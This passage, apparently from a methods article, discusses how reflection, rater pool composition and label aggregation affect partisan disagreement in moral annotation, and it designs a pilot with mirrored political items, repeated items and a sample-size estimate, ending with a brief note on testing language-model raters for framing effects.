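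Reflection should help when raters can check something. In the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, searching for evidence brought liberals and conservatives closer together, and Gustafsson and colleagues reduced the bias by showing percentages next to raw counts. If a project has an answer key for some items, it can also test whether reflection makes raters more accurate. When a case depends entirely on values, asking raters to search the web will probably add cost without bringing the two sides closer.

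#### A one-sided pool

Once the sides differ, the composition of the pool matters by arithmetic alone. If 90% of the raters in the worked example belonged to side A, reflection would raise the chance that a five-rater majority condemns the act from 72% to 89%. Unbalanced pools are fairly common. For example, Sap and colleagues had about twice as many liberals as conservatives in their main study.

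Agreement can also depend on who the raters are. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for arguments with unstated parts in political text. Under the same guidelines, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches, mainly because of which raters worked on each batch rather than its content. The project had only five raters, so one unusual rater could have a large effect on agreement.

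Recruiting a mix of ages and genders does not guarantee a mix of moral views. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) scored raters on five moral foundations, such as how much they care about harm or loyalty, and found no significant relationship between these scores and gender, age or the raters' role as stakeholders. A project that needs politically balanced raters has to ask them about their politics.

If reflection widens the gap between the two sides in a balanced pool of raters, the average stays the same, which is the best case for the final label. But balance is the wrong aim for a factual question. If one side is right and the other wrong, a balanced pool averages the two answers, and the raters would do better with evidence.

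#### Majority voting and weighting by confidence

How a project combines labels determines how much of the gap reaches the final dataset. Majority voting discards the minority's labels, and that minority can be large. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared each rater's labels with the majority label on eight tasks. On a task of detecting disgust in text, 27 of the 82 raters had very low agreement with the majority (kappa below 0.3), as did about a third of the raters on a sentiment task.

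Weighting each vote by the rater's confidence adds another risk, because reflection can then change the label without changing any rater's verdict. Suppose two raters condemn an act with a confidence of 7 out of 9, and three consider it acceptable with a confidence of 5. The weighted vote is 15 to 14 for acceptable. If reflection makes each of the two condemners one point more confident, the vote becomes 16 to 15 for condemning the act. Stanley and colleagues found that people grew more confident after reading balanced reasons, but nobody has shown that one side gains more than the other, and weighting does little harm if both gain equally.

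Majority voting works well when an item has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes, since those mistakes tend to cancel out. On contested moral items, a project can store every rater's label and publish how the labels split. Reflection may still widen the disagreement between raters, but anyone who uses the data can see it.

### A pilot to find out

A labelling team can test its own reflection step before adopting it by randomly assigning raters to label quickly or reflectively. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* gave one group a 12-second deadline and made another think for at least 20 seconds. But a compulsory delay may achieve little by itself, as Isler and Yilmaz found with reasoning problems, so the reflective group should do exactly what the team plans to ask of its raters. A third group should label at its usual pace, to show how reflection compares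 with current practice.

Some people in the quick group will miss the deadline, and if the team drops their answers, the groups are no longer comparable. Bago and colleagues also collected an unhurried answer from everyone in the quick group, and checked whether the result held when those answers replaced the missing ones. This treats the missed items as if reflection had no effect on them, so it biases the estimate toward finding no effect.

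#### Matched items

Every political item needs a second version in which the sides are reversed. For example, a café owner refuses to serve a customer because of a campaign badge, which is Democratic in one version and Republican in the other. Each rater should see only one version, since Uhlmann's students seem to have repeated their first answer when they saw both. Bago and colleagues also showed each participant only one version of each climate argument.

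The table gives invented figures for the share of each party that condemns the owner, along with two measures. The average gap is how much more often Democrats condemn the owner than Republicans do, averaged over both versions. Favouritism is how much more often people condemn the owner when the customer is on their own side.

| | Democratic badge: Democrats / Republicans | Republican badge: Democrats / Republicans | Average gap | Favouritism |
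|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick labelling | 70% / 50% | 60% / 60% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Reflective, if bias grows | 80% / 40% | 55% / 65% | 15 points | 25 points |
| Reflective, if values diverge | 85% / 45% | 75% / 55% | 30 points | 10 points |

A team that used only the Democratic badge would see the gap grow from 20 to 40 points in both reflective cases, and would need the twin to tell them apart. When favouritism grows, raters are applying a standard more strictly to the other side than to their own, which is hard to defend as a sincere principle. When only the average gap grows, Democrats and Republicans disagree more than before about whether owners may turn customers away at all.

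This still does not prove motive. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the standard designs in this field often undermine causal conclusions. Swapping a badge also changes what raters believe about the person wearing it. A rater may think that one party's supporters are more likely to have provoked the owner. The team can reduce the problem by stating the relevant facts in the text and asking raters what they assumed.

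#### Repeated items, recorded politics and sample size

A few items should appear twice, some time apart, so that the team can measure random error in each group. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw some pairs of texts again after a long delay and in reverse order, which makes it harder to recognise a pair and repeat an answer from memory. If reflection only removes random errors, raters should contradict themselves less often, and both the average gap and favouritism should grow by the same proportion. Response time can't replace this check, since Boerstler and colleagues found that people who took longer over a case tended to judge it less consistently, presumably because the case was hard for them.

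Raters should report both their party and their ideology, because Briggs and colleagues found that the choice between such measures can change the result. Kahan regards both as stand-ins for the groups people belong to. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, few ordinary people define themselves by ideology, but their political outlook is a decent indicator of those groups. Asking about politics at the end avoids reminding raters of it before they start, though Bago and colleagues asked at the end in one experiment and at the beginning in another and got similar results.

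The outcome is the partisan gap in the reflective group minus the gap in the ordinary or quick group, calculated separately for the average gap and for favouritism. For factual statements that underlie a verdict, the team can add Thaler's test, which also distinguishes motivated reasoning from other errors, such as giving too much weight to prior beliefs.

The pilot has to be fairly large. Suppose the gap is 30 points with quick labelling and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40 at the 5% significance level. The pilot would then need about 690 independent labels from each party in each group, or roughly 2,750 across two groups. If each rater labels 20 cases and each rater's answers are weakly correlated (0.1), about 400 raters would be enough. Detecting a five-point rise would take four times as many raters. A pilot of ordinary size can therefore rule out an increase as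 large as the doubled gap in the worked example, but it cannot show that reflection has no effect.

Teams that use language models as raters can run the same test more cheaply. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) sets out what evidence each conclusion needs. A verdict that changes when only the political framing changes establishes a framing effect. To show that the effect follows the model's own leanings, the team must measure those leanings separately. A claim of motivated reasoning also requires a record of the model's steps, showing whether it searches harder or switches to a different analysis when the first result goes against what it already favoured.
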